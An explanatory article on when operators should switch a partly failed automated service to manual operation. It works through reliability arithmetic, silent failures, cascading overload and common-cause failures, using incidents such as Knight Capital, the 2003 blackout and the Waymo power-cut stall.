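# When to switch from a partly failed automated system to manual operation

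## The decision and what it depends on

Many automated services run on several machines or programs that do the same work side by side, such as a bank of servers, a fleet of robots or a pool of AI agents. If some of them fail while the rest keep working, the operator has to choose between leaving the automation running and switching it off so that people can take over. The choice is hard because a partly failed system still does useful work, often more than people could do in its place, while the failed parts may be doing damage.

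The example used throughout is a service with ten units, each of which can complete 100 tasks an hour. Customers submit 700 tasks an hour. With the automation off, staff can complete 300 an hour by hand.

A *unit* here is one of several parts that do the same work. *Capacity* is the number of tasks a system can complete correctly per hour, so the ten units together have a capacity of 1,000. *Demand* is the number of tasks that arrive per hour. The *manual fallback* is the people, tools and procedures that do the work when the automation is off. For now, the example assumes that staff make no errors and that the handover is instant, though neither is true in practice.

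### When one, three or six units stop

Suppose a failed unit simply stops. With one unit down, the other nine can complete 900 tasks an hour, 200 more than customers ask for, so customers notice nothing. With three down, capacity equals demand at 700. The service still keeps up, but it has no reserve, and one more failure or one busy hour will leave work undone.

With six units down, the remaining four complete 400 tasks an hour and leave 300 undone. Switching at this point would leave 400 undone, because the staff can complete only 300, though an operator might well want to switch. On these figures, the automation completes more tasks than the staff until the seventh failure, when the two are equal, and the staff complete more only from the eighth.

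All of these are cases of *partial failure*, in which some units have failed or work at a reduced rate while others still work normally. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses the term somewhat more broadly, for any failure that leaves a system offering only part of its service. Its examples are slow, limited and emergency service.

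The *switching threshold*, k, is the smallest number of working units at which the operator keeps the automation running. A *strict threshold* is a high k, which means switching to manual operation after few failures. With k = 8, the example service switches at the third failure, although the seven remaining units could still do all the work. A *lenient threshold* is a low k. With k = 4, the automation runs through six failures and the service switches at the seventh. The binomial calculation in the next section gives how often a service will have k or fewer working units.

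### Units that stop and units that carry on wrongly

The calculation changes if the failed units keep running. Here, a *silent failure* means that a unit keeps producing output but the output is wrong. Avižienis and colleagues use the term for a unit that delivers nothing at all, and their "unsignalled failure", which no warning accompanies, is closer to the sense used here. A silently failed unit reduces capacity as much as a stopped one, because none of its work is correct, and it also does harm with every task it handles.

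The faulty unit also keeps receiving tasks because nothing marks it as faulty. If the service spreads its 700 hourly tasks evenly, each unit gets 70, whether or not it works properly. The table gives the hourly results.

| Failed units | If they stop | If they fail silently | If staff take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 right | 630 right, 70 wrong | 300 right, 400 undone |
| 3 | 700 right | 490 right, 210 wrong | 300 right, 400 undone |
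| 6 | 400 right, 300 undone | 280 right, 420 wrong | 300 right, 400 undone |
| 8 | 200 right, 500 undone | 140 right, 560 wrong | 300 right, 400 undone |

When six units have failed, the right choice depends on how they failed. If they have stopped, the operator should keep the automation. If they are failing silently and nobody can tell which ones, the operator should switch to manual operation, because the staff complete more tasks correctly and produce no wrong results. The only exception is if a wrong result is worth more than no result. With three silent failures, the choice depends on how much worse a wrong result is than a missing one, and a later section gives a break-even rule for this.

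An even split is also the mild case, because each task depends on only one unit. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes a harder case in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where one request fans out to many servers through a shared set of network switches. If there are n switches and the request makes m trips, the chance that it passes through any particular switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m. With ten switches and twenty trips, the chance is 88%, so one switch that silently drops packets will slow most requests. Adding switches protects well against switches that stop, but it can make the service worse in this situation because each new switch could develop the same fault.

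Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to a common assumption in fault-tolerant design, that a component is either working correctly or stopped. They use the term *gray failure* for cases in which users have problems but the system's own monitor reports no fault. For instance, a server may keep sending its regular "alive" signal while the part that handles requests is stuck.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that Facebook had found hundreds of processors that produced wrong results without any visible fault. *SiliFuzz* (2021) argues that such errors are often more dangerous than crashes, because engineers build most server software to survive crashes but not bad data.

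AI agents are also prone to silent failure. In the astrophysics tests reported in *Plausible but Wrong* (2026), agents failed mainly by returning confident, incorrect results and seldom by crashing. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed one live assistant system for eight weeks and documented 22 failures that no automated indicator showed. In one, a language model received the text of an error page instead of its usual material and reported it to the user as news of a crisis at an AI company. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output caught about 70% of them. Wu selected only silent failures, so the study cannot show how common they are among failures in general. Delays this long would still matter in the example service, where one silently failing unit would produce 910 wrong results in 13 hours and about 100,000 in 60 days.

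### The false switch and the missed switch

An operator can err by switching to manual operation when the automation is sound (a *false switch*) or by failing to switch when it is not (a *missed switch*).

In the example, a false switch cuts output by 400 tasks an hour, from the 700 that the units were completing to the 300 that staff can manage. Four hours of unnecessary manual work leave a backlog of 1,600 tasks. Ten working units have spare capacity for 300 tasks an hour, so they need more than five hours to clear it. If three units have stopped in the meantime, there is no spare capacity, and the backlog remains until someone repairs a unit or demand falls.

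The harm from failing to switch to manual operation depends almost entirely on how the units failed. If eight have stopped and the operator doesn't switch, the service completes 200 tasks an hour instead of the 300 staff would have completed, a fairly modest loss. If six have failed silently, the service issues 420 wrong results an hour, which somebody will later have to find and undo.

On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital failed to switch to manual operation in time when its automated order router malfunctioned. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges through eight servers. A technician had installed new software on seven but overlooked the eighth, where an old program started running again and kept sending orders without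 registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. From 212 customer orders, the router produced some four million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that pointed to the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which caused the same fault there.

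Seven of Knight's eight servers were working when the trouble began. Capacity was not the problem, so almost any threshold based on the number of working units would have let the system keep running. The SEC found that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. More recent advice ties the decision to the quality of the output. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), issued jointly with American and other agencies, calls on operators of industrial systems to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance and safety limits.

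It is hard to reduce one error without increasing the other. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the software tools that six AI models were using for simulated tasks. The models reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, and in 26.8% when it had worked. As a loose illustration, suppose the ten units of the example reported problems at those rates. Ten sound units would produce 2.7 reports on average, and a service with six silent failures would produce 4.6, which is a small difference between a healthy service and one that gets most of its work wrong. The models tested were smaller or older than the best of late 2026, whose rates may be better.

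### Five quantities

To set a threshold, the operator needs estimates of five things.

1. The capacity left. This is the number of tasks that the remaining units can complete correctly per hour, with slow units counted at their actual rate. In the example it is 400 after six failures.
2. The chance that failures come together. If units fail one at a time, the operator can often repair the first before the fourth goes. A *common-cause failure*, in which one shared cause brings down several units at once, leaves no such interval, and it also casts doubt on the units that still seem to work.
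3. The capacity of the fallback. The example puts it at 300. If the true figure is 150, the staff do better than the automation only once nine of the ten units have stopped.
4. The harm done by failed units. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when its harm is similar in cost to the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude greater. An operator who faces catastrophic failures may want to switch with most of the units still sound.
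5. The cost of switching. A handover takes time and can lose work in progress. If nobody completes anything for half an hour, the example service falls 350 tasks behind before the staff have started, and it will pay something again on the way back.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how closely some of these factors are linked. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask human staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and a burst of requests created a backlog that delayed replies. This could happen without any defect in the cars, because the power cut led many of them to call on the same staff at once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) puts the number of stalled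 cars at over 1,500. At a hearing the following March, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles, without which outsiders can hardly estimate how many requests its staff could handle.

### Options short of switching everything

So far the operator has had to choose between leaving the automation on and turning all of it off. Several of the other options do better in the example.

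*Isolation* means taking a failed unit out of service while the others continue, which turns a silent failure into a stopped unit. With six silent failures, the service gets 280 tasks right and 420 wrong each hour. Once the operator isolates those six, the other four can work at their full rate and complete 400 tasks correctly, and staff don't have to take over any. But the operator must know which units have failed, and the remaining units must be able to handle the extra load. Huang and colleagues describe an Azure storage server that was short of space and kept crashing when it received new data. When the system removed it, the load on the remaining servers rose and the same failure spread to more of them.

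The operator can also cut demand. With four units left, the operator can refuse or postpone 300 tasks an hour, choosing which ones instead of leaving that to their order in the queue. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes this for electricity grids, using rotating power cuts that spare clinics and lifts.

The operator can also move only part of the work. After six failures, the example service's four remaining units complete 400 tasks an hour and the staff can complete another 300, which meets the full demand of 700 if the tasks divide cleanly and the staff are not already busy with repairs. The work can also move to another form of automation instead of to people. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance allows a return to either traditional automation or manual work, and *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* proposes that traffic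 lights fall back on fixed timings.

Switching everything to the staff makes most sense when many units are producing wrong results and nobody can tell which. If the manual fallback can't handle that much work, the operator can stop the service altogether. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026), a design for linked computer models that help to run physical systems, includes safe shutdown among its fallbacks, along with excluding the doubtful part, local control, a more cautious policy and human override. It holds that a fallback should aim for safety or a minimum service rather than the best performance. For Knight, stopping would have meant losing some business for a morning. Stopping is less simple for a taxi in the road. Waymo paused its service during the power cut and told its cars to pull over and park, but according to the SFCTA, people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases,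 and stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

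## How much capacity is left after some units fail

An operator who sets a threshold in advance can't know how many units will be working at any given moment, but can calculate how likely each number is. Suppose that each of n units is down with probability q, whatever the state of the others. The chance that exactly j of them are working is then

P(j) = C(n, j) × (1 − q)^j × q^(n − j)

Here (1 − q)^j is the chance that j particular units all work, q^(n − j) is the chance that all the others are down, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j units out of n. If each working unit completes c tasks an hour, the average capacity is n(1 − q)c. The standard deviation, which measures how much capacity typically differs from that average, is c√(nq(1 − q)).

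With ten units that each handle 100 tasks an hour and q = 0.1, the average capacity is 900 tasks an hour, with a standard deviation of about 95. With q = 0.25, the average is 750 and the standard deviation about 137. The table gives the chance of each number of working units, and of that number or fewer.

| Working units | Capacity | Chance, q = 0.1 | This many or fewer | Chance, q = 0.25 | This many or fewer |
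|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.349 | 1 | 0.056 | 1 |
| 9 | 900 | 0.387 | 0.651 | 0.188 | 0.944 |
| 8 | 800 | 0.194 | 0.264 | 0.282 | 0.756 |
| 7 | 700 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.250 | 0.474 |
| 6 | 600 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.146 | 0.224 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.0015 | 0.0016 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.00014 | 0.00015 | 0.016 | 0.020 |

Reliability engineers call a service that needs at least k of its n units a *k-out-of-n system*. The probability that at least k units work is the sum of P(j) from j = k to j = n, where P(j) is the probability that exactly j units work. *Algebraic Reliability of Multi-State k-out-of-n Systems* (Pascual-Ortigosa, Sáenz-de-Cabezón and Wynn, 2020) explains the two ways of counting used in the literature. A system marked "G" works if at least k units work, and one marked "F" fails if at least k units fail. A service that needs eight of its ten units is therefore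 both 8-out-of-10:G and 3-out-of-10:F. Misreading 8-out-of-10:G as 8-out-of-10:F would suggest that the service can lose seven units, when it can lose only two.

The example service needs seven working units to meet its demand of 700. The chance of having at least seven is 0.987 if q = 0.1 but only 0.776 if q = 0.25, even though the average capacity of 750 still exceeds demand. Power engineers usually express such a shortfall in two other ways, and *A Multi-State Model for the Reliability Assessment of a Distributed Generation System* (Li and Zio, 2012) includes both. The *loss of load expectation* is the time for which demand exceeds capacity, and the *expected energy not supplied* is the amount that customers go without. In the example with q = 0.1, demand is expected to exceed capacity for 112 hours a year, leaving about 12,800 of 6.1 million tasks undone.

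These figures hold only if units fail independently. Common-cause failures, covered in the next section, make large losses more likely. *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark* (2026) measures their effect against the independent case.

### Failure rates and repair rates

For units that go through repeated cycles of failure and repair, q depends on two rates. If λ is the number of failures per hour of running and μ is the number of repairs per hour of repair work, then

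q = λ / (λ + μ)

*A Fast and Accurate Failure Frequency Approximation for k-Terminal Reliability Systems* (2017) uses this formula for the parts of a network, assuming both rates are constant. *Generation adequacy evaluation* (2024), a set of Iowa State University lecture notes on power stations, also expresses it in terms of time. If a unit runs for m hours on average before it fails, and is then down for r hours, q = r / (m + r).

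A unit that runs for 90 hours and then takes 10 to repair has q = 0.1. If the repair takes 30 hours, q is 0.25, so slower repairs alone could explain the whole difference between the two halves of the table above. Values near 0.1 are realistic for some large machines. According to Utility Dive, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) put the equivalent figure for conventional power stations at 9.2% in 2025. Historically, it rarely exceeded 8%.

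The time r starts when the unit fails, which may be long before anyone starts to repair it. If a unit fails once in 1,000 hours, needs an hour's repair, and sets off an alarm at once, q is 0.001. The delays in Wu's study of silent failures ranged from 13 hours to 60 days, which would give the same unit a q of 0.014 to 0.59.

The formula also assumes that repair starts as soon as a unit fails. If the example service has a single technician who repairs one unit at a time, any other failed units have to wait, so the units are no longer independent. With random running times averaging 90 hours and random repair times averaging ten hours, the chance of having at least seven working units then falls from 0.987 to 0.707. If nobody repairs anything, q rises steadily. A service that starts a 48-hour weekend with ten working units and no technician has only a 0.35 chance of ending it with at least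 seven.

Two services with the same q can cross a threshold at very different rates, because q is only the share of time that a unit is down. Iowa State University therefore also calculates how often each state occurs and how long it lasts. The service drops below k working units when exactly k are working and one fails, which happens P(k) × k × λ times an hour. The next table applies this to the example, with 90 hours of running, ten hours of repair and enough technicians.

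| Threshold k | Share of time with fewer than k units | Crossings | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.0% | 151 a year | 4.1 hours |
| 7 | 1.3% | 39 a year | 2.9 hours |
| 6 | 0.16% | 6.5 a year | 2.2 hours |
| 4 | 0.0009% | one in 19 years | 1.5 hours |

An operator with k = 8 would have to hand over to staff about three times a week, typically for half a shift. If the units ran for 900 hours and took 100 hours to repair, q would still be 0.1, but there would be only 15 handovers a year, each lasting about 41 hours. The frequent, short handovers would suit a team that is always on hand, while the rare, long ones would suit a fallback that is slow to start but can keep going for days.

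### Why more units do not always help

Suppose a service needs 80% of its units, however many it has. Whether having more units makes it safer depends on q.

| Chance that each unit is down | 5 units | 10 units | 20 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 0.919 | 0.930 | 0.957 | 0.999 |
| q = 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.678 | 0.630 | 0.560 |
| q = 0.25 | 0.633 | 0.526 | 0.415 | 0.149 |

The share of units that are down averages q for any number of units n, but its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)/n), which shrinks as n grows. When q is 10%, the standard deviation is 13 percentage points with five units and three with 100. The share therefore stays close to q in a large service, so a shortfall is rare if q is below the 20% that the service can tolerate. If q is above 20%, a large service will hardly ever have enough units, though a small one sometimes will. If q is exactly 20%, the chance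 of having enough units falls towards one half as n grows.

The improvement at q = 0.1 isn't smooth, because units come in whole numbers. A service with nine units needs 7.2 of them, which means eight, so it can lose only one. Its chance of meeting the rule is 0.775, much lower than with five or ten units. Anyone who writes a threshold as a percentage should check how many failures it allows.

If demand stays at 700 and the operator buys extra units, each addition raises the share of units that the service can lose and still meet demand. With q = 0.25, the chance of having seven working units rises from 0.776 with 10 units to 0.946 with 12 and 0.990 with 14. Splitting the same total capacity into smaller units does not raise the tolerated share. If q is above that share, the operator has to repair faster, buy more reliable units, add capacity or promise less.

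### Units that slow down, and units of different sizes

When units differ, a count of working units can mislead, so the right figure to compare with demand is the total the units deliver. In an example from Iowa State University, a power system has two 3-megawatt generators and one 5-megawatt generator. If customers need 7 megawatts, the system can lose a small generator but not the large one, even though two generators remain in either case.

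The same applies to a unit that works at a reduced rate. One can calculate the distribution of the sum with a *generating function*, a polynomial in which the powers stand for amounts of output and the coefficients for their probabilities. Suppose that each unit of the example service runs at full speed with probability 0.80, at half speed with probability 0.15, and not at all with probability 0.05. Taking 50 tasks an hour as one step, the function for one unit is

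G(z) = 0.05 + 0.15z + 0.80z²

Multiplying the functions of two units adds their outputs and collects all the ways of reaching each total:

G(z)² = 0.0025 + 0.015z + 0.1025z² + 0.24z³ + 0.64z⁴

The coefficient of z², 0.1025, is the probability that the two units together deliver 100 tasks an hour, either because both are at half speed or because one is at full speed and the other has stopped. For ten units, raising G(z) to the tenth power and adding the coefficients from z¹⁴ (700 tasks an hour) to z²⁰ gives a 0.980 chance of meeting demand. With two states per unit, the method reduces to the k-out-of-n sum.

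It is tempting to avoid this by treating a slow unit as either working or failed. Yeh (2026), in *Exact Multistate Reliability and Upgrade Design for Heterogeneous HBM Systems*, works out the error for computer memory whose parts may deliver full, reduced or no bandwidth. Let α be the share of full output that a slow unit delivers, and let p_full and p_slow be the probabilities of full and reduced speed. Counting slow units as fully working overstates average capacity by the fraction

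(1 − α)p_slow / (p_full + αp_slow)

and counting them as failed understates it by

αp_slow / (p_full + αp_slow)

In the example, counting slow units as working and counting them as failed both give an error of 8.6%, since a half-speed unit lies midway between the two. The errors in the chance of meeting demand are much less equal. Counting slow units as working gives 0.999 instead of 0.980, a small difference that reduces the expected shortfall from 171 hours a year to nine. Counting them as failed gives 0.879, or a shortfall of more than 1,000 hours a year.

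Yeh also shows that neither shortcut is always more accurate. With eight units, a demand equal to the output of six, and slow units running at 30% of full output, counting slow units as working overstated the chance of success by 30%. Counting them as failed caused no error, because five full units and three slow ones deliver only 5.9 units' worth, so slow units can never make up for a missing sixth full unit. With slow units at 70%, counting them as working overstated the chance of success by 8%, and counting them as failed understated it by 17%. A small error in average capacity does not guarantee a small error in the chance of meeting demand.

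Power companies use a compromise, the equivalent outage rate behind the 9.2% figure above. NERC's *Performance Indexes and Equations* (2023) converts a seasonal reduction in output into outage hours by multiplying the lost capacity by the hours available and dividing by the unit's maximum capacity. By this method, 20 hours at half speed count as ten hours of outage. The units in the example would have an equivalent q of 0.125, and the k-out-of-n sum would give 0.973, fairly close to 0.980. This may be good enough for a first estimate, but it preserves only the average and can be inaccurate near a threshold, for the same reason as the other shortcuts.

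The full distribution can also be used to decide which unit to repair first. Yeh derives the rule that improving a unit makes a difference only when the others fall short of demand by an amount that the improvement would cover. In the example, bringing a half-speed unit up to full speed lets the system meet demand it would otherwise miss 2.4% of the time, when the other nine deliver exactly 600 tasks an hour. Restarting a stopped unit at full speed does so 8.0% of the time, more than three times as often, though it adds only twice as much output.

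Pascual-Ortigosa and colleagues trace the first extension of k-out-of-n systems to several speeds to a 1978 paper, which rated the whole system by the state of its kth-best unit. That rating makes sense where k units must each reach a certain standard. It does not suit a service like this one, where outputs add up and only the total matters. With k = 7, six full-speed units and four half-speed ones would count as a half-speed service, although together they complete 800 tasks an hour.

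### Waiting times when spare capacity runs out

When a unit stops, its tasks go to the others. With ten units and 700 tasks an hour, each unit is busy 70% of the time. With eight it is busy 87.5% of the time, and with seven it has no idle time at all. Customers notice a change well before that point, because tasks arrive unevenly and sometimes find every unit occupied. If tasks arrive at random in one shared queue and vary randomly in length, the average wait before a unit starts on a task is

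W = B / (capacity − demand)

where B is the chance that a new task finds all the working units busy. Since the bottom line is the spare capacity, the wait climbs steeply as that approaches zero. In the example, a task takes 36 seconds to complete. The average wait is 2.7 seconds with ten units, 6.9 with nine and 23 with eight. If demand then rises to 750, eight units keep customers waiting for 58 seconds, and at 790 for nearly six minutes.

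With seven units and a demand of 700, the queue has no stable average and tends to grow for as long as the situation lasts, because capacity unused in a quiet minute is lost and the service has none to spare for catching up. Seven units are therefore enough only if tasks arrive at a perfectly even rate. A service whose customers won't wait needs eight. The chance of having at least eight working units is 0.930, compared with 0.987 for at least seven.

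A long queue doesn't solve this. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in its guide to running large services, describes a server that can queue ten times as many requests as it can handle at once. If the queue is full, a request that needs 100 milliseconds of work takes 1.1 seconds. For steady traffic, the chapter recommends a queue that holds at most half as many requests as the server can handle at once, so that the server turns requests away early when it can't keep up.

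### When overload causes more failures

In the calculation so far, four working units complete 400 tasks an hour even when customers submit 700. That is an upper limit, and many systems complete fewer when overloaded. In an example from Google, one of two groups of servers handles 1,000 requests a second. When the other group fails, the first receives 1,200, runs out of memory or processing time, and completes far fewer than 1,000.

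When the remaining servers are overloaded, requests take longer, pile up and occupy memory. Work on answers that arrive after the customer's deadline is wasted. A slow but working server may fail its health check, and the program that distributes requests then sends its share to other servers. Automatic retries add more requests. If a server can accept 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100, it rejects 100, which come back a second later on top of the new ones. It then receives 10,200 and rejects 200, and so on.

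Suppose each unit in the example crashes if it receives more than 110 tasks an hour. Three failures leave seven units with 100 tasks each, and the service keeps running. A fourth failure leaves six units with 117 tasks each, so they crash too, and capacity drops from 700 to zero. A lenient threshold of k = 4 would then be meaningless unless the operator also limited demand, because the service would never settle at four, five or six working units.

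In the North American blackout of August 14, 2003, failures spread as load moved from failed power lines to those still working. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* found that three high-voltage lines of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, failed within 36 minutes while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. Each loss pushed more current through the remaining lines, and the extra heat made the second line sag further. Each line failed because it touched a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, not because it was overloaded. The load transfer therefore made matters worse but was not the original cause.

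On August 14, 2003, the main alarm server in FirstEnergy's control room failed at 2:41 p.m. The alarm program moved to a backup server while still stuck, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, investigators concluded that the wider outage might have been averted if FirstEnergy had cut demand around Cleveland and Akron. At 4:06 p.m. the failures began to spread out of control, and within seven minutes they had crossed much of the northeastern United States and Canada. By the interim count, 263 power plants shut down. Berkeley Lab's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003) reports that the affected area had an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand.

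To recover from overload, a service usually needs its load cut well below what it handled before it failed. In another of Google's examples, a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second starts to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because the few servers that have restarted receive all of it and crash again. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load has to come down to about 1,000. In the example service, the first unit to restart would receive 700 tasks an hour, so the operator would have to hold demand to about 100 for each unit that has restarted.

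A backlog can have the same effect after the original fault is gone. During an outage at Amazon's cloud business AWS in October 2025, a fault in a database called DynamoDB stopped another system from renewing its records of the company's physical servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* dates the database errors from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. Pacific time. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that so many renewals were waiting by then that new ones kept timing out. Getting all the records in order took roughly another three hours and required restarts to empty the queues. It would therefore have been too early to count those servers as capacity as soon as the database recovered.

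Spare units reduce the risk. In an example from Google, each cluster breaks at 5,000 requests a second and peak demand is 19,000. Four clusters can carry this, and about six allow for the loss of two. Google warns that such planning can't protect a service that loses a large part of its equipment at once, so servers should also reject excess requests early and with little computation. Because this protection is seldom used, it may not work when needed, and Google suggests regularly running a few servers close to overload to test it.

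If some tasks matter more than others, the operator can keep those running and cut back the rest. Weiss, Younessi and Steinhorst (2023), in *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems*, simulated cars in which the surviving computers shut down minor functions to restart critical ones. With a balanced mix of critical and minor functions, this needed 80% less extra computing capacity than running a duplicate of every critical function, and the critical functions were just as reliable. The minor functions became less reliable because a working computer might shut them down. If 400 of the example's 700 hourly tasks are critical, four units are enough for them. With q = 0.1, fewer than four units would be working for about five minutes a year, while the service would fall short of the full demand for 112 hours a year.

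## Failures that hit many units at once

For ten independent units with q = 0.1, the binomial calculation gives a 0.1^10 chance that all are down, or one in ten billion, which amounts to about three milliseconds a year. A single power cut, faulty update or maintenance mistake that disabled all ten would be enough to show that this figure is too low. At Knight Capital, a maintenance mistake spread a fault to all of the firm's servers.

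### The beta factor

Reliability engineers most often account for common-cause failures with the *beta factor*, β, which dates from 1975. It is the fraction of each unit's failures caused by events that fail the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) notes that β is still the default in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The paper gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and higher values for units that share their surroundings, design or maintenance.

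Suppose that β = 0.1 in the example service and that a shared failure takes as long to repair as a single one. Shared failures then keep the whole group down for βq = 1% of the time. During the other 99%, each unit is down independently with probability

q₀ = (q − βq) / (1 − βq) = 0.09 / 0.99 ≈ 0.091

which keeps the total for each unit at 0.1. The chance that all n units are down is

βq + (1 − βq) × q₀^n

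For ten units, the chance of losing them all is about one in a hundred instead of one in ten billion. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, which does not contain n, so the chance would be the same for twenty units. Even with β = 0.01, it is one in a thousand.

| Units working | Share of time, independent failures | Share of time, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 8 | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Fewer than 7 | 1.3% | 1.9% |
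| Fewer than 6 | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| Fewer than 4 | 0.0009% | 1.0% |
| None | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

The first row improves slightly because failures that happen together leave more time with few units down. The service can't meet its demand of 700 for 167 hours a year, up from only 112. The number of tasks left undone grows much more, from 12,800 to about 70,000, because nothing works for 88 of those 167 hours.

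Shared faults can also cause a system to miss a tight reliability target. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) plans for robots to maintain data centres in space, with a target fleet availability of about 99.95%. If the k-out-of-n sum gives 0.9995, but a shared fault disables the whole fleet with probability 0.001, availability falls to 0.999 × 0.9995 = 0.9985. This triples yearly downtime from about four hours to 13. Extra robots of the same kind can't recover the loss, so Turyshev calls for independent power supplies and recovery software. The paper describes leaving shared events out of an otherwise excellent calculation as a common engineering mistake.

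Shared causes also make retries less effective. Suppose a task fails one time in ten, and the service then tries it on three more units, each with the same failure rate. If the attempts fail independently, one task in 10,000 remains undone. If a tenth of the first failures come from something in the task that makes every unit fail, Turyshev's formula gives about one task in 100.

### Where a value for β comes from

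Few operators have seen enough shared failures to measure β. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates it from the design instead. An analyst grades the system on eight features, such as physical separation, testing and safety culture, then adds up the points for each grade and divides the total by a fixed number to get β. A unit can share different causes of failure with different neighbours, so each group it belongs to gets its own β. The remaining share of the unit's failures is treated as independent.

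Their worked case is the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, which has eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions. For the group of all eight, β was 0.045 for hardware and 0.43 for software. For the two processors in one division, it was 0.12 and 0.57. Only 0.3% of a processor's software failures were independent of the others. Bao and colleagues chose the software weights themselves, so these figures are judgements, not measurements. It is still easy to believe that software failures are shared more often than hardware failures. As *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out, physical wear can affect machines independently, but the same can't be assumed of design faults. With β = 0.43, all ten units of the example service would be down more than 4% of the time.

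### Why β cannot give the whole distribution

In the beta-factor model, either one unit fails or all of them do, but real causes often disable only some of the units. Data on pairs of units isn't enough to determine which pattern applies, as two versions of the example service show. In both versions, each unit fails once in 90 hours of running.

In the first version, 90% of a unit's failures affect it alone and 10% take down all ten units. In the second, every failure comes from a shock that has a 10% chance of taking down each unit, independently of the others. Watching just two units would not reveal the difference, because in both versions, when one fails, the other fails with it 10% of the time. But while all ten are running, the first version loses all of them at once about every 900 hours, and the second about once in ten million years. The second loses four or more at once roughly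 every 700 hours, so it is no safer for a service that needs seven units.

Lagos and Ávila compared six such models after setting them to agree on every pair of units. In systems of 30 units with β at 5%, the average number of units lost in the first failure ranged from 1.05 to 1.91. With β at 50%, it ranged from 1.94 to 15. An operator therefore can't rely on a single β to set a threshold at six or four units, and needs records of how many units failed together in each incident.

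Lagos and Ávila also tested whether the number of failures is a good basis for deciding when to repair a system. On 22 networks with up to 30 components, they compared the best rule of the form "repair after r failures" with a rule based on the expected time until the whole system fails, given which components are down. The second rule was never worse, and its median saving was 4.2%, with a maximum of 54%. It does better when some components matter more than others, such as the only remaining link between two halves of a network. The units in the example service are interchangeable, so this rule would use no information beyond the count. Knowing which components were down also mattered less when failures came in large batches, because the next batch was likely to bring the system down anyway.

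### Diversity and its price

The usual remedy is *diversity*, which means using units that differ in design, supplier or software so that one fault can't affect them all. Suppose the shared failures in the example come from a fault in the program, and the operator runs two different programs on five units each. Each program fails on all five of its units at once 1% of the time, independently of the other.

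| Programs | Chance that no unit works | Hours a year short of demand | Tasks undone a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, on ten units | 1 in 100 | 167 | 70,000 |
| Two, on five units each | 1 in 10,000 | 253 | 52,000 |
| Five, on two units each | about 1 in 500 million | 152 | 18,000 |

Using two programs makes a total loss much rarer but shortfalls more frequent, because either program can fail and leave at most five units working. The service improves on every measure only if each program runs on few enough units that the service can do without them.

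Five programs are expensive. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software blog Shape of Code, puts the cost of N independent versions at about N times that of one, but adds that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. The operator also has to test and update every version. Bao and colleagues warn against adding diversity everywhere, since some shared failures hardly matter. In the shutdown system they studied, 95% of the failure probability came from the control rods jamming together, which a second program would not prevent.

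The table also assumes that different programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately at two universities, 27 programmers each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed the experiment.

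Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need, no experiment can justify the assumption that units fail independently.

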